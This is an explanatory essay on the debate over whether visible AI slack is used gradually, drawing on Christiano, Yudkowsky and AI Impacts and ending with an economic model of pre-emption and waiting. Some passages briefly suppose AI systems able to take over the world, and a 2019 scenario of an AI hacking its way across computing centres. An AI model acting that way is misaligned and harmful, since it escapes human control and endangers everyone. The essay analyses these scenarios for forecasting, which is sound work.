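# The efficient-market argument that visible AI slack is exploited gradually

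## Slack, jumps and market efficiency

The efficient-market argument about AI slack is part of a long-running debate over how suddenly artificial intelligence will advance. Slack is any existing but unused way of making AI systems better, such as idle computing power, untried methods, or trained models that run below their full ability. One worry in the debate is that slack will build up and then come into use all at once, making AI systems far more capable within weeks or days. The efficient-market argument is that visible slack will be used gradually if using it is profitable. Slack is visible when at least some people who could act on it know that it exists. Somebody will use part of it early, a competitor will use some more, and little will remain for a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the argument's best-known defender.

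Much planning depends on whether visible AI slack is in fact exploited gradually. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, links large jumps on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can) to the chance that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage and the chance that a single deployment settles a great deal at once. If progress comes in smaller steps, governments and developers can observe weaker systems in use before stronger ones arrive.

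### Hardware, algorithms and inference

Hardware slack is computing capacity that exists but isn't being used. In AI it is usually called "overhang", which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. The owners of the first working system could then soon run many copies of it, because suitable chips would already be plentiful. If the software arrives earlier, while hardware is still expensive, they can run only a few copies at first and add more as chips get cheaper.

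Algorithmic slack is the room to get more from existing hardware by using better methods. A courier can finish sooner in the same van by planning a better route, and a better training method likewise gets more out of chips that a firm already owns. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes new algorithms that exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. That description also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, which profit-seekers cannot yet exploit.

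Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. A model has inference slack when it would give better answers if its operators used more computation on each one, for instance by letting it write out long intermediate working or by generating many answers and picking the best. Operators can exploit some of this slack without any new training, by paying for more computation per answer.

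Writers define "overhang" differently. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use several definitions and that the author's friends gave still others. The most common answer among the friends was that a hardware overhang means enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, a definition the post rejects as useless. It proposes that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. An overhang in this sense can exist without one in AI Impacts' sense. For example, a developer that spends a small part of its budget on its largest training run could perhaps make the next one ten times bigger within months, while the world's chips could still run only a handful of copies of a powerful system.

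### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from past progress. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years, as the time the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same improvement minus the time that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example in which a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general, if the past rate is r units a year, a rise from x₀ to x₁ over t years has size (x₁ − x₀)/r − t. For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.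 AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of ten years as substantial and one of a hundred years as large.

Its illustration comes from computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and publishes their ratings. In a chart of those ratings, AI Impacts identified a jump in 2007 worth slightly more than five years of progress at previous rates. A later AI Impacts study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, put the jump at four years, dated it to 2008 and attributed part of it to faster test computers, which the association seems to have introduced at the same time as a strong new program. Both estimates are below ten years. The revision shows that an apparent jump in software performance can partly reflect faster hardware.

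Two of the method's conventions matter for slack. It excludes first appearances, because going from zero scooters to one, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress and reveal very little. It also assigns size zero to an advance that only restores a stalled trend, because it subtracts the waiting time. Suppose a law froze AI development for three years, and its repeal then released exactly three years' worth of improvements in a month. People would find that month startling, but the formula, applied from the last advance before the freeze, would give a discontinuity of zero.

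### Technical measures and value

Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure used. For a new cotton gin, AI Impacts lists measures including the amount of cotton it can clean per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, the amount each worker cleans per day, and the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton. The laboratory rate can jump without a sudden fall in cost.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found that the first nuclear weapons represented about seven thousand years of progress in explosive power per kilogram at the earlier rate, but there was no similar jump in power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb of the 1946 design cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. The average was about $111,000 per ton when the cost of the Manhattan Project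 was spread over the nine bombs that existed by then. TNT had cost around $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, and AI Impacts describes the evidence as weak. The conventional figure covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figure is closer to the price of a whole weapon, which makes conventional bombs look cheaper by comparison than they were.

AI Impacts offers a theoretical reason to expect such a pattern. Imagine that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, and that current guns manage 100. Manufacturers would develop the faster gun as soon as buyers were willing to pay enough to cover the work, when it still cost nearly a hundred times as much as the slower one. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would barely change. AI Impacts does not know how well the evidence supports this explanation. Its *Were nuclear weapons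 cost-effective explosives?* argues more simply that people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most, and that there are plenty of small improvements to find. People care more about explosive power per dollar than about explosive power per unit of weight.

### Whether, how fast and when

Christiano measures AI "takeoff", the passage of advanced AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, by economic growth. He calls it slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reproduces this definition, which extends to other intervals in the same ratio, so that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3 per cent a year, according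 to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate. A four-year doubling takes about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff includes a period of growth that no living person would recognise as normal. When AI Impacts checked the rule against estimates of historical world output, it found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and the other, on sparser records, in the millennia before that, when farming began.

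*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, uses simple arithmetic to show how quick a "slow" takeoff can be. Suppose AI can fully replace human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, world output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, taking the total from about 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest of a full doubling. This satisfies Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, even though AI output grows from about 1 per cent of human output to 300 per cent in five years.

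Whether AI progress jumps off its trend, how steep the trend is, and when any of this happens are separate questions. Astral Codex Ten compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is close in height to its neighbours but the slope is very steep. The comparison introduces a forecast by Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with no jump along the way.

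The word "slow" has made the confusion worse. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had used it for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and called those of months or years moderate. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes its writer's long-held assumption that Christiano's term also meant more calendar time. The writer now weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster on average, and recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. "Smooth" better describes what the efficient-market argument supports, because even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think that progress will be gentle or that its most dramatic stretch is far off.

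Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a sharp takeoff, disputes Christiano's yardstick. In their published discussion, he readily predicts that no four-year doubling will come first, but he denies that world output is the thing to watch. He expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because he thinks regulators and slow adoption will keep AI's products out of the economy while the technology advances. If he is right, output measures adoption, and its trend might not change before a jump in what AI can do.

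### Efficient prices and efficient use

Economists call a market efficient, roughly, when traders have already taken the known opportunities for profit. If a share sells for $80 and well-informed traders know it is worth $100, they buy it until the price reaches about $100. An outsider who believes he has found an easy profit should therefore wonder why professionals haven't already taken it.

This story is about a wrong price disappearing. Where it holds, prices are efficient, meaning that the price of an asset reflects what people know about it. Efficient use is a different property. It means that people are already using the known ways of getting more out of what they have. If an AI company leaves half its chips idle through bad management and every investor knows it, the share price may be exactly right, low enough to allow for the waste, while the chips stay idle. A company may also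 run every chip at full capacity while a mania doubles its share price.

The argument about slack depends on AI companies using their resources efficiently. A trader can correct a price by placing an order, but to use up slack, somebody has to hire engineers, buy or divert chips and run experiments that may fail. The person who notices the waste may also have no authority to end it. So even proof that stock markets value AI companies correctly would not show that the companies have used up their slack. As in finance, though, people who see a possible gain have a motive to pursue it.

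Astral Codex Ten compares a failure of efficient use to a company that designs increasingly brilliant products but, through an oversight, has no sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales jump overnight from near zero to millions of units. To an outsider, the company seems to have gained vast new powers, although its products had been good for years. Such a jump requires a chief executive who ignored obvious profit all that time. Christiano thinks AI companies will not do this, because they will make any trivial change that would make their product ten times better.

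AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to hardware. If adding chips were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers should already be using extremely large numbers of them by the time AI reaches any given level of ability. A jump from hardware would then require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for example because somebody found an algorithm that made far better use of the same machines.

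## The argument and the people who make it

AI Impacts' reasoning about chips is one case of a more general argument. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The slack is visible.
2. Using it pays whoever uses it.
3. They can use part of it and get part of the gain.
4. Several actors have both the means and the permission to use it.
5. Together they use slack faster than it builds up.

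Therefore little slack remains at any time, and progress is smooth.

Each premise rules out a different way for slack to pile up. Developers won't adopt a training method that they don't know about or that loses them money. If a method is worthless until it is complete, the first firm to complete it gets the whole gain at once. If a single firm controls the necessary chips, it can leave them idle without losing anything to a rival. A law that binds every firm can also keep chips idle. Even many eager firms will fall behind if chips and new methods arrive faster than engineers can put them to work.

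The conclusion makes two claims, that visible slack is exploited and that this happens gradually, and the first can be true without the second. Suppose someone discovers a method that makes every chip a hundred times more productive, and all developers adopt it within a week. Progress would jump even though they left no slack unused. Smooth progress therefore also requires that new slack arrive in small amounts, or that people need a long time to exploit it. Christiano expects this mainly because valuable technology usually takes a lot of work.

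Astral Codex Ten traces the gradualist position to Robin Hanson, an economist who was already defending it in 2008. Hanson expected the first advanced AIs to be human brains copied into software, which now looks less likely than it did then. Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Two pieces on the question came out on 24 February 2018. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced AI Impacts' collection of reasons to expect a jump, and noted that Christiano had had much the same idea at the same time. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow takeoff is more likely, because people can usually make a slightly worse version of something before they can make the thing itself. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published a transcript in which Yudkowsky quotes Christiano's essay and answers it passage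 by passage.

The passage closest to the efficient-market argument answers a reason to expect a jump. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that can afford to train a powerful system can also afford to run a great many copies as soon as training ends. Christiano replies that before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. If a developer can raise $X for a system that could take over the world, then it was "almost certainly worth it" for someone to raise $X/2 six months earlier for one that could radically transform the world but not take it over, because that investor would have collected six months of enormous profits.

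Suppose X is $10 billion and the developer raises it in July. A rival could have raised $5 billion in January. The rival's system would be out of date by July, but until then it would have no equal and could earn back its cost. Buyers in July would already have January's system, so the new one would improve on that instead of on nothing. The same reasoning applies to the $5 billion project and to the one before it. Four halvings lead back to a $625 million project two years before the $10 billion one. This chain of earlier projects makes the path smooth, since a single precursor would only divide one big jump into two. The chain starts with the earliest system good enough to repay its cost.

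The $X comparison concerns whether the earlier project was worth funding. The argument also requires that somebody would have funded it, and other passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce from the essay give reasons to expect that. Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, and he expects designers to make early AI systems as useful as they can. If a broad ability to learn is very helpful, they will build it in as early as possible, even if doing so is slower or more expensive. For the same reason, he expects usefulness to improve steadily, while features that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly.

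Christiano supports the premise about partial gains by claiming that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Yudkowsky rejects this step, arguing that a precursor with nearly all of the technology may have almost none of the effect.

Yudkowsky allows that the $X comparison makes "a kind of sense", but only for someone who has already ruled out rapid self-improvement and sharp thresholds, and who assumes developers can make the system do what they want. Investors can't count on profits from a system they can't control. He grants that the early profits may come. A company, he says, might make a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months without doubling world output or changing the eventual outcome. On his view, an earlier project could earn its investors a large return and still leave a huge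 gap in power between its system and the next.

### Cheap improvements and cheap copies

AI Impacts made its point about chips in reply to an argument about brain size. If humans can do far more than their evolutionary relatives mainly because their brains are bigger, then giving an AI more hardware might make it disproportionately better. AI Impacts answered that it would be surprising if developers "left that value on the table until the end". This answer assumes that developers know roughly what more chips would do, that they gain by adding them, and that they can add them gradually. The last assumption fits chips unusually well. A firm can buy ten thousand, measure the improvement and then decide whether to buy ten thousand more, whereas half of a new method may do nothing.

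Another worry is that software is easy to copy. A developer that has built one AGI can soon have a huge number of them, which would look like a jump in the total amount of intelligence in use. AI Impacts answers that almost every product takes much more effort to make the first time than to make again, so if easy copying caused jumps, they would be common. A new audio player, for example, can spread quickly to many machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

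Copying a program onto more computers does not by itself change the percentage gained by improving it. Suppose a million computers run a program that does 95 units of work a day, and their owners switch to one that does 100. The total rises from 95 million units to 100 million, or by about 5 per cent. This is the same percentage as on a single computer, because copying multiplies the old and new output by the same million.

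AI Impacts accepts that if the computers had been running nothing comparable, the total would have gone from almost nothing to 100 million. Human-level software written at the time of its analysis would have been much better than whatever the world's computers were running, and might have spread fast. But it would already have been a jump by other measures before anyone copied it. AI Impacts concludes that copying may amplify a jump, but that it is hard to see how it could create one.

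AI Impacts answers the worry about training costs in the same way, but finds it more plausible that it has missed a stronger form of this worry. A jump would require developers to find a design much better than usual, or a first design already powerful compared with other ways of solving the same problems. So the reply about copying works only if a slightly worse system is already in wide use, and Christiano's $X comparison gives a reason to expect that.

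### More work and more workers

In a September 2021 group chat that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published, Christiano suggested that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that this was closely related to why so few people were working on it. Rob Bensinger, another participant, asked whether the reason no large industry was racing to build aeroplanes was that everyone could foresee that the inventors would capture little of the value. Christiano then added two beliefs about technology in general.

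He based this on his belief that doing things generally takes a lot of work, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology. He also believed that larger returns generally draw more people to a problem, which he called a slightly less strong fact about sociology. He said the two combine "disjunctively", apparently meaning that either would be enough to make a jump unlikely. If a powerful technology takes a lot of work, its makers will pass through many weaker versions on the way. If it needs little work but promises large returns, many people will have looked for it and somebody will probably have found it early.

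The belief about work helps explain why using slack promptly would lead to smooth progress. A discovery that needs years of engineering can't transform an industry in a week, even if everyone hears of it on the same day. The belief about returns supports the premise that several actors will act, but implies that it holds more strongly in some fields than in others. A tiny field with little money in it may be full of unused ideas. Christiano thinks that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work. He sees this as an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

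Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher in the same chat, suggested a defence that doesn't rely on economics. If people in many other fields very rarely discover facts that have a large immediate impact, one can infer that some unknown cause makes such discoveries rare, and expect it to apply to AI too. Shah started with a probability of about 5 per cent for such a jump in AI, as if one technology in twenty had made one, and saw nothing about AI that called for a large revision. Bensinger accepted the form of the inference but doubted that it was strong, and he objected that undiscovered facts can cause surprises even in a perfectly efficient market. Shah's version could still hold if one of the five premises failed, but because it doesn't identify the cause, it gives little help in deciding whether AI is an exception.

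### The same hardware, slightly earlier

Commenters in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) applied the argument to hardware slack. Their exchange began with a scenario in which an AI hacks into a computing centre and uses its capacity to break into the next one. Defenders would probably catch an AI with a low chance of success, so hardly any AIs would try. Once the chance passed some threshold, the strategy would suddenly become feasible.

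One commenter then argued that ordinary hardware overhang has no such threshold. Before any AI reaches a high level of ability by exploiting spare hardware, another will exploit the same hardware and reach a somewhat lower level. The earlier AI might have slightly worse algorithms, or less or lower-quality training data. The commenter found it curious that neither Christiano nor AI Impacts had given this reply in their posts against sudden takeoff.

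Another participant understood the worry about hardware overhang to be that software holds AI back until a conceptual insight suddenly lets people use the machines they already have. This participant replied that if the slightly earlier AI comes before that insight, it can't exploit the spare hardware. If it comes after, it already has a sudden advantage over everything that preceded it, so the jump has still happened, only a little sooner.

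The dilemma is sound if the insight is all or nothing. But suppose it consists of ten improvements that each let a model get somewhat more out of the same chips. Developers will then have an AI with six of the improvements before they have one with all ten, and it will already use some of the slack. The idle chips are equally visible in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the knowledge of how to use them arrives all at once.

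One commenter in the thread recalled Christiano arguing that, by the time a highly capable AI could hack its way across the world's computers, slightly weaker AIs would already have taken the easy targets. The commenter added that this reply fails if progress is already discontinuous, but that assuming this to defend the hacking scenario would be circular. Gradualists risk a similar mistake if they simply assume that a slightly weaker AI always comes first, because that assumes much of the smoothness they set out to prove.

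The same dispute returned in 2025 over a hypothetical kind of AI that would work more like a brain than current language models do. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* predicts that once such an AI does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take very little further work, perhaps zero to 30 person-years. The post anticipates the reply that if a much more powerful kind of AI existed, someone would already have found it, and calls this a classic Christiano-style rebuttal.

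A commenter responded that a related argument is much stronger. Whoever finds the new approach will first have an incomplete version, and may combine it with language models, so that its gains partly merge with existing trends. The early version will also be inefficient, and might need a thousand times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top human experts. The commenter therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

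This is a better answer to the 2019 dilemma than pointing to a slightly earlier AI, because it doesn't require the insight to come in parts. Even if the insight arrives all at once, developers still have a large inefficiency to remove, and they can use or sell what they have in the meantime. But the answer depends on the first working version being inefficient. If the writer is right that the remaining work would take only a few person-years, the period of partial use could be very short.

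The writer also questions the premise that developers use slack faster than it builds up. A gradualist can say that developers will already have exhausted any one easy source of improvement and that something else now limits progress, but can't say this of every source. Something must keep systems short of superintelligence for a long time while still letting them do impressive things, and the writer can't see what it would be. The commenter's candidates are the slow improvement of algorithms and limits on how fast developers can add computing power or manufacturers can produce it.

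Self-improvement makes the timing even more important. Christiano holds that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that "before" might mean a month or even an hour. A company needs months to raise money and hire engineers, so it couldn't exploit the mediocre system if the great one followed an hour later. Christiano would be right about the order of events, but the slack would still be exploited all at once.

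### Yudkowsky's list of missing premises

In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take much work, but said that this alone hardly separates his view from Christiano's. According to Christiano and colleagues, he identified three further assertions on which the gradualist conclusion depends:

- The project takes $100 billion.
- Several parties invest $10 billion first.
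- The $10 billion already buys much of the benefit, because scaling is smooth and has no really large thresholds.

The assumption about total cost matters because it rules out a small team surprising everybody. If a world-changing system costs $100 billion, its builders need large investors, who will want to see results from smaller projects first. Yudkowsky thinks the work may sometimes need only 20 or 200 people, and that groups of core researchers often don't scale well past about 50. If so, extra money wouldn't necessarily bring the result sooner, and rivals with larger budgets might have no advantage.

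The assumption about several investors introduces competition. A single firm with a $10 billion system could keep it secret or delay its release, but when there are several such firms, each has to worry that another will sell first. The assumption about early benefits corresponds to the premise about partial gains. Yudkowsky denies that it always holds, arguing that the final system doesn't always have predecessors that can do much of what it does.

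His figures also span a larger difference in cost than Christiano's comparison. Christiano compared a project with one at half its cost, while $10 billion is a tenth of $100 billion, or about 3.3 halvings. If each halving of cost goes back six months, the $10 billion projects would come about 20 months before the $100 billion one. The gradualist then has to defend the claim that a system costing a tenth as much already delivers much of the benefit, which is stronger than the same claim about a system at half the cost.

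### How sure they are

Christiano's "almost certainly" applies to a comparison between two neighbouring projects. He is much less sure about how fast takeoff will be. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning one in which world output does not double over four years before it first doubles in a single year, at about 30 per cent. He gives 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky expects. Yudkowsky calls it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling.

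AI Impacts isn't convinced by any argument it has seen that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where such jumps are extremely rare. But it notes that many thinkers disagree, and it considers the question open. Grace wrote in 2018 that she didn't find any of the arguments on her list very compelling yet. She added that she was probably missing things, since many people who had thought about the matter still saw a substantial probability of "local takeoff", in which one small group or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world.

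The commenter who restated the argument in 2025 expects a takeoff of about six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance that it takes closer to a decade. They think it possible but unlikely that a rough outline of how the brain works would make everything come together at once, especially before AI can automate AI research.

In the 2021 chat, Bensinger objected to excessive confidence in gradual progress. He could understand someone giving a 25 per cent chance to a world more like the one Yudkowsky expects while finding Yudkowsky's confidence absurd. But he couldn't understand how the rough efficiency of machine learning could, by itself, push the chance of AGI arriving out of the blue down to 5 per cent.

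## A simple model of when slack is used and how big the first step is

Rough efficiency rules out fewer jumps when more slack has to build up before using it is worthwhile. A small model can illustrate what determines how much slack is needed, though its figures are invented.

### The smallest step worth taking

Let s be the available slack, measured in months of progress at the earlier rate. If s is 6, using the slack would improve AI systems as much as six months of that progress did. To use it, a developer must pay a fixed sum F, for instance to hire a team and run experiments. The project succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, each month of progress creates total value v. The developer captures a share c of that value, and customers and imitators get the rest.

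The developer's expected income is p × c × v × s. The project pays only if this is more than F, which means that

s > s* = F / (p·c·v).

So s* is the smallest step anyone will take. Slack below that level can be visible to everyone and still go unused, because using it would lose money. If developers differ in their costs or chances, the one with the lowest s* sets the limit.

Suppose v is $1 billion. A cheap and fairly safe project, perhaps a change to the software that trains models, might have a cost F of $0.2 billion, with p = 0.8 and c = 0.5. Each month of slack is then worth $0.4 billion to the developer in expectation, and s* is half a month, which would be too small to see on most charts of AI progress. An expensive and doubtful project, such as a new kind of chip that needs its own factories, might have F = $10 billion, p = 0.2 and the same c. Each month of slack is then worth only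 $0.1 billion in expectation, and s* is 100 months, or more than eight years.

A step of 100 months is a little short of the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial, and any part of it that only made up for stalled progress would not count toward that threshold.

The second s* is 200 times the first because the second project costs 50 times as much and is a quarter as likely to succeed. The captured share matters just as much as the chance of success. If rivals copied the cheap project so quickly that its developer kept 5 per cent of the value instead of 50, s* would rise from half a month to five months. A bigger market lowers s*. If a month of progress were worth $10 billion, s* for the expensive project would fall to ten months. This fits Christiano's view that large industries progress more smoothly, as long as the cost of projects doesn't grow as fast as the market.

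The formula covers only slack that somebody has found, since nobody can work out the return on a project they haven't thought of. It also treats every month of progress as equally valuable. If the first 20 months of improvement were worth nothing and the next one made a system saleable, nobody would pay for a step of less than 21 months, however little it cost.

### Holds, partial use and roll-out

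Suppose that research and chip production create half a month of new slack every month. In the cheap case, one project a month is enough to keep up. In the expensive case, developers wait 200 months, or nearly 17 years, for enough slack to justify one project. The premise that people use slack faster than it builds up therefore holds easily in the first case but fails for long periods in the second.

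A hold is a law, order or voluntary decision that temporarily stops people from using slack. If slack is s₀ when the hold begins and grows by g months per month, then s₀ + g·h is available when the hold ends after h months. The first step after the hold is the larger of that amount and s*. If g is one half, a two-year hold adds 12 months of slack, so in the cheap case the first step is at least 12 months, about 25 times its usual size.

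The same hold may make no difference to the expensive project. If the hold begins with 20 months of slack, it ends with 32, and developers would have kept waiting without it. If it begins with 95 months, developers would otherwise have acted ten months later, and the hold raises their step from 100 months to 107. So a hold enlarges the step most where people would otherwise have used the slack quickly. This assumes the work that creates slack continues during the hold. If that work stops too, there is less slack to use when the hold ends.

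The first step is smaller when a project can be run on a reduced scale. If a developer could run a tenth-size version of the expensive project for $1 billion, with the same chance of success, that version would be worth running once there were ten months of slack. But some projects have fixed costs. If $5 billion of the $10 billion went on a factory that every version needed, no version would be worth running with less than 50 months of slack.

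A test can help even when the project is indivisible. If the first $1 billion reveals whether the expensive project will work, the developer spends the other $9 billion only if it will. Four times out of five, the developer loses $1 billion instead of $10 billion. The test is worth its cost if 0.2 × (0.5s − 9) is more than 1, which requires more than 28 months of slack instead of more than 100.

After a project succeeds, a gradual roll-out can spread the step over time. If 100 months' worth of improvement comes into use evenly over 50 months, it adds two months' worth of progress to each month's usual one. Progress then runs at three times its old pace for about four years, without a jump in any single month.

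Steelmaking shows how slow this can be. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of economic research, describes the basic oxygen furnace, a major technical breakthrough that dates from 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964, 15 years later. The furnace accounted for 12.2 per cent of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80 per cent in 1980.

Software can spread much faster than furnaces. Roll-out also smooths only measures that depend on how widely people use a technology, such as economic output. A measure of the best existing AI system would jump by the full 100 months as soon as one laboratory had a working version.

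### Pre-emption

At s* a developer only breaks even, so one with no rivals would rather wait for more slack. In the cheap case, six months of slack appear each year, worth an expected $2.4 billion to the developer. Twelve projects a year would cost $2.4 billion and leave no profit. Two projects, each using three months of slack, would cost $0.4 billion and bring in almost as much, since waiting would only delay some of the income a little.

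This plan doesn't work when the developer has a rival. If one developer intends to act when there are three months of slack, another can act at two months and take the profit, so the first does better by acting even earlier. Economists call this pre-emption, and in this model it pushes the size of the first step down towards s*.

Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* explains the effect by applying a model from Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968) to land. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year on an eastern farm. On an empty western plot, the amount they could earn rises by ten each year and reaches 200 in some future year t, which is the best time to move west. But if the plot goes to whoever occupies it first, a farmer will move a year earlier and accept 190 in order to own it from then on. Somebody else will move a year before that and accept 180.

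At a discount rate of 10 per cent, meaning that income a year away counts for about a tenth less, this race brings the move forward by ten years. At that point the plot earns only 100 a year, half what the same resources earn in the east. The losses before year t exactly cancel the gains after it, so the new land yields no net benefit. In this example, the number of years by which the race brings the move forward is one divided by the discount rate, so it would be 20 at 5 per cent.

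By the same logic, rivalry can make people use slack too early rather than let it pile up. But the farmers race because the winner keeps the land forever. Haddock notes that limiting the length of a patent weakens the race, because the winner gets less. AI developers who expect rivals to copy an improvement within months have even less to gain from racing.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses a race between firms to adopt a technology. The cost of adopting it falls over time, so each firm has a reason to wait. As Hoppe explains the two-firm case, a firm earns most while it is the only adopter and least while its rival is. Suppose the best date for a first adopter is month 24. If one firm plans to adopt then, the other will plan for month 23, and the first will respond with month 22. The planned date keeps moving earlier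 until going first is worth no more than going second.

The race happens because neither firm can commit to a date and each can react quickly to the other. Hoppe contrasts this with an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which both firms commit to their dates at the start. In that model, the first adopter keeps its advantage because the other firm can't move ahead of it.

Fudenberg and Tirole also identify an exception. If the gain from pre-empting is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt late. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms in a growing market and similarly finds that they invest at the same time if demand is volatile enough. Rivals who wait and then move together could release a lot of slack in one step, so having several able developers doesn't guarantee small steps.

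The evidence from industries is mixed. Hoppe cites a study of American daily newspapers adopting a new kind of printing press between 1964 and 1967. In markets where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the press, as one would expect if rivalry speeds adoption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little evidence that a firm's place in the order of adoption influenced when it adopted them.

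*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the big cloud companies' investment in AI as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers' computing work and partnerships with model developers. It adds that defensive investment can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little. Under Barzel's model, we would expect a race to produce such poor returns.

### The option to wait

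Waiting can also be worthwhile because a developer expects to learn something. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Once the firm has built the factory, it can't recover the money. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability.

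At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, so building it yields a profit of $300. But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price rises. That would give it an even chance of an $850 profit next year, which is worth about $386 today, or $86 more than building now. The firm should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642.

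A firm that invests now gives up the option to wait, which is valuable only if the firm can't recover its money and the opportunity will still be there next year. Experiments on idle chips often don't meet the first condition, because a developer can move the chips to other work if an experiment fails, while a new chip factory is much harder to put to another use.

The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1982) calculate in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. At that ratio, a developer would wait until slack reached twice s*, and the first step would grow from half a month to one month in the cheap case and from 100 months to 200 in the expensive one.

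A firm may also wait for a better version of the technology. Hoppe reports that uncertainty about technological progress discouraged makers of printed circuit boards from adopting the available process. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Gaurav Tewari, who works at a venture-capital firm, applies this idea to firms that buy AI systems, whose decisions affect the speed of a roll-out. The paper models a company that can install a system now, run a small pilot or wait.

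A key quantity in the model is the share of future AI progress that an installed system can absorb without another costly installation. Suppose that share is 30 per cent and there is a 90 per cent chance that installing a system next year will be profitable. Ignoring what the company would learn by using a system now, a slight rise in the expected quality of next year's AI adds three times as much to the value of waiting as to the value of installing today. So faster progress can make customers slower to commit. A pilot may still be worthwhile, because the company learns how to use AI without committing to today's version. However, the model leaves out competition, which is the main reason to hurry.

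Waiting for information makes sense only if the information will arrive anyway. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (2026), Crouzet and Eberly point out that companies often have to invest in research to get the information. A pharmaceutical company, for example, can't find out whether a drug works until it runs trials. Greater uncertainty can then increase investment, because the company can stop if early results are bad and continue if they are good. Crouzet and Eberly suggest this could explain why spending on research falls less in recessions than spending on buildings and equipment.

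Much AI slack resembles the drug example more than the widget factory example. To learn whether a training method works at a larger scale, a developer has to try it, unless a competitor tries it first and the result gets out. The expensive case shows the same effect. Being able to stop after a bad result from the $1 billion test cut the required slack from 100 months to 28.

### When rivals race and when they wait

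Hoppe's model combines pre-emption with learning from a competitor. Two firms consider a technology that may or may not be profitable, and both find out whether it is when one of them adopts it. The firms race for the temporary advantage of being first if success is likely enough, but if it is unlikely, each waits because it would rather let the other take the risk.

This would probably widen the gap between the two cases of slack. An 80 per cent chance of success favours a race, which would keep the steps in the cheap case close to half a month, while a 20 per cent chance favours waiting, which could push the first step in the expensive case well beyond 100 months. The dividing line between racing and waiting depends on the other figures in Hoppe's model, so 80 and 20 per cent are only a rough guide.

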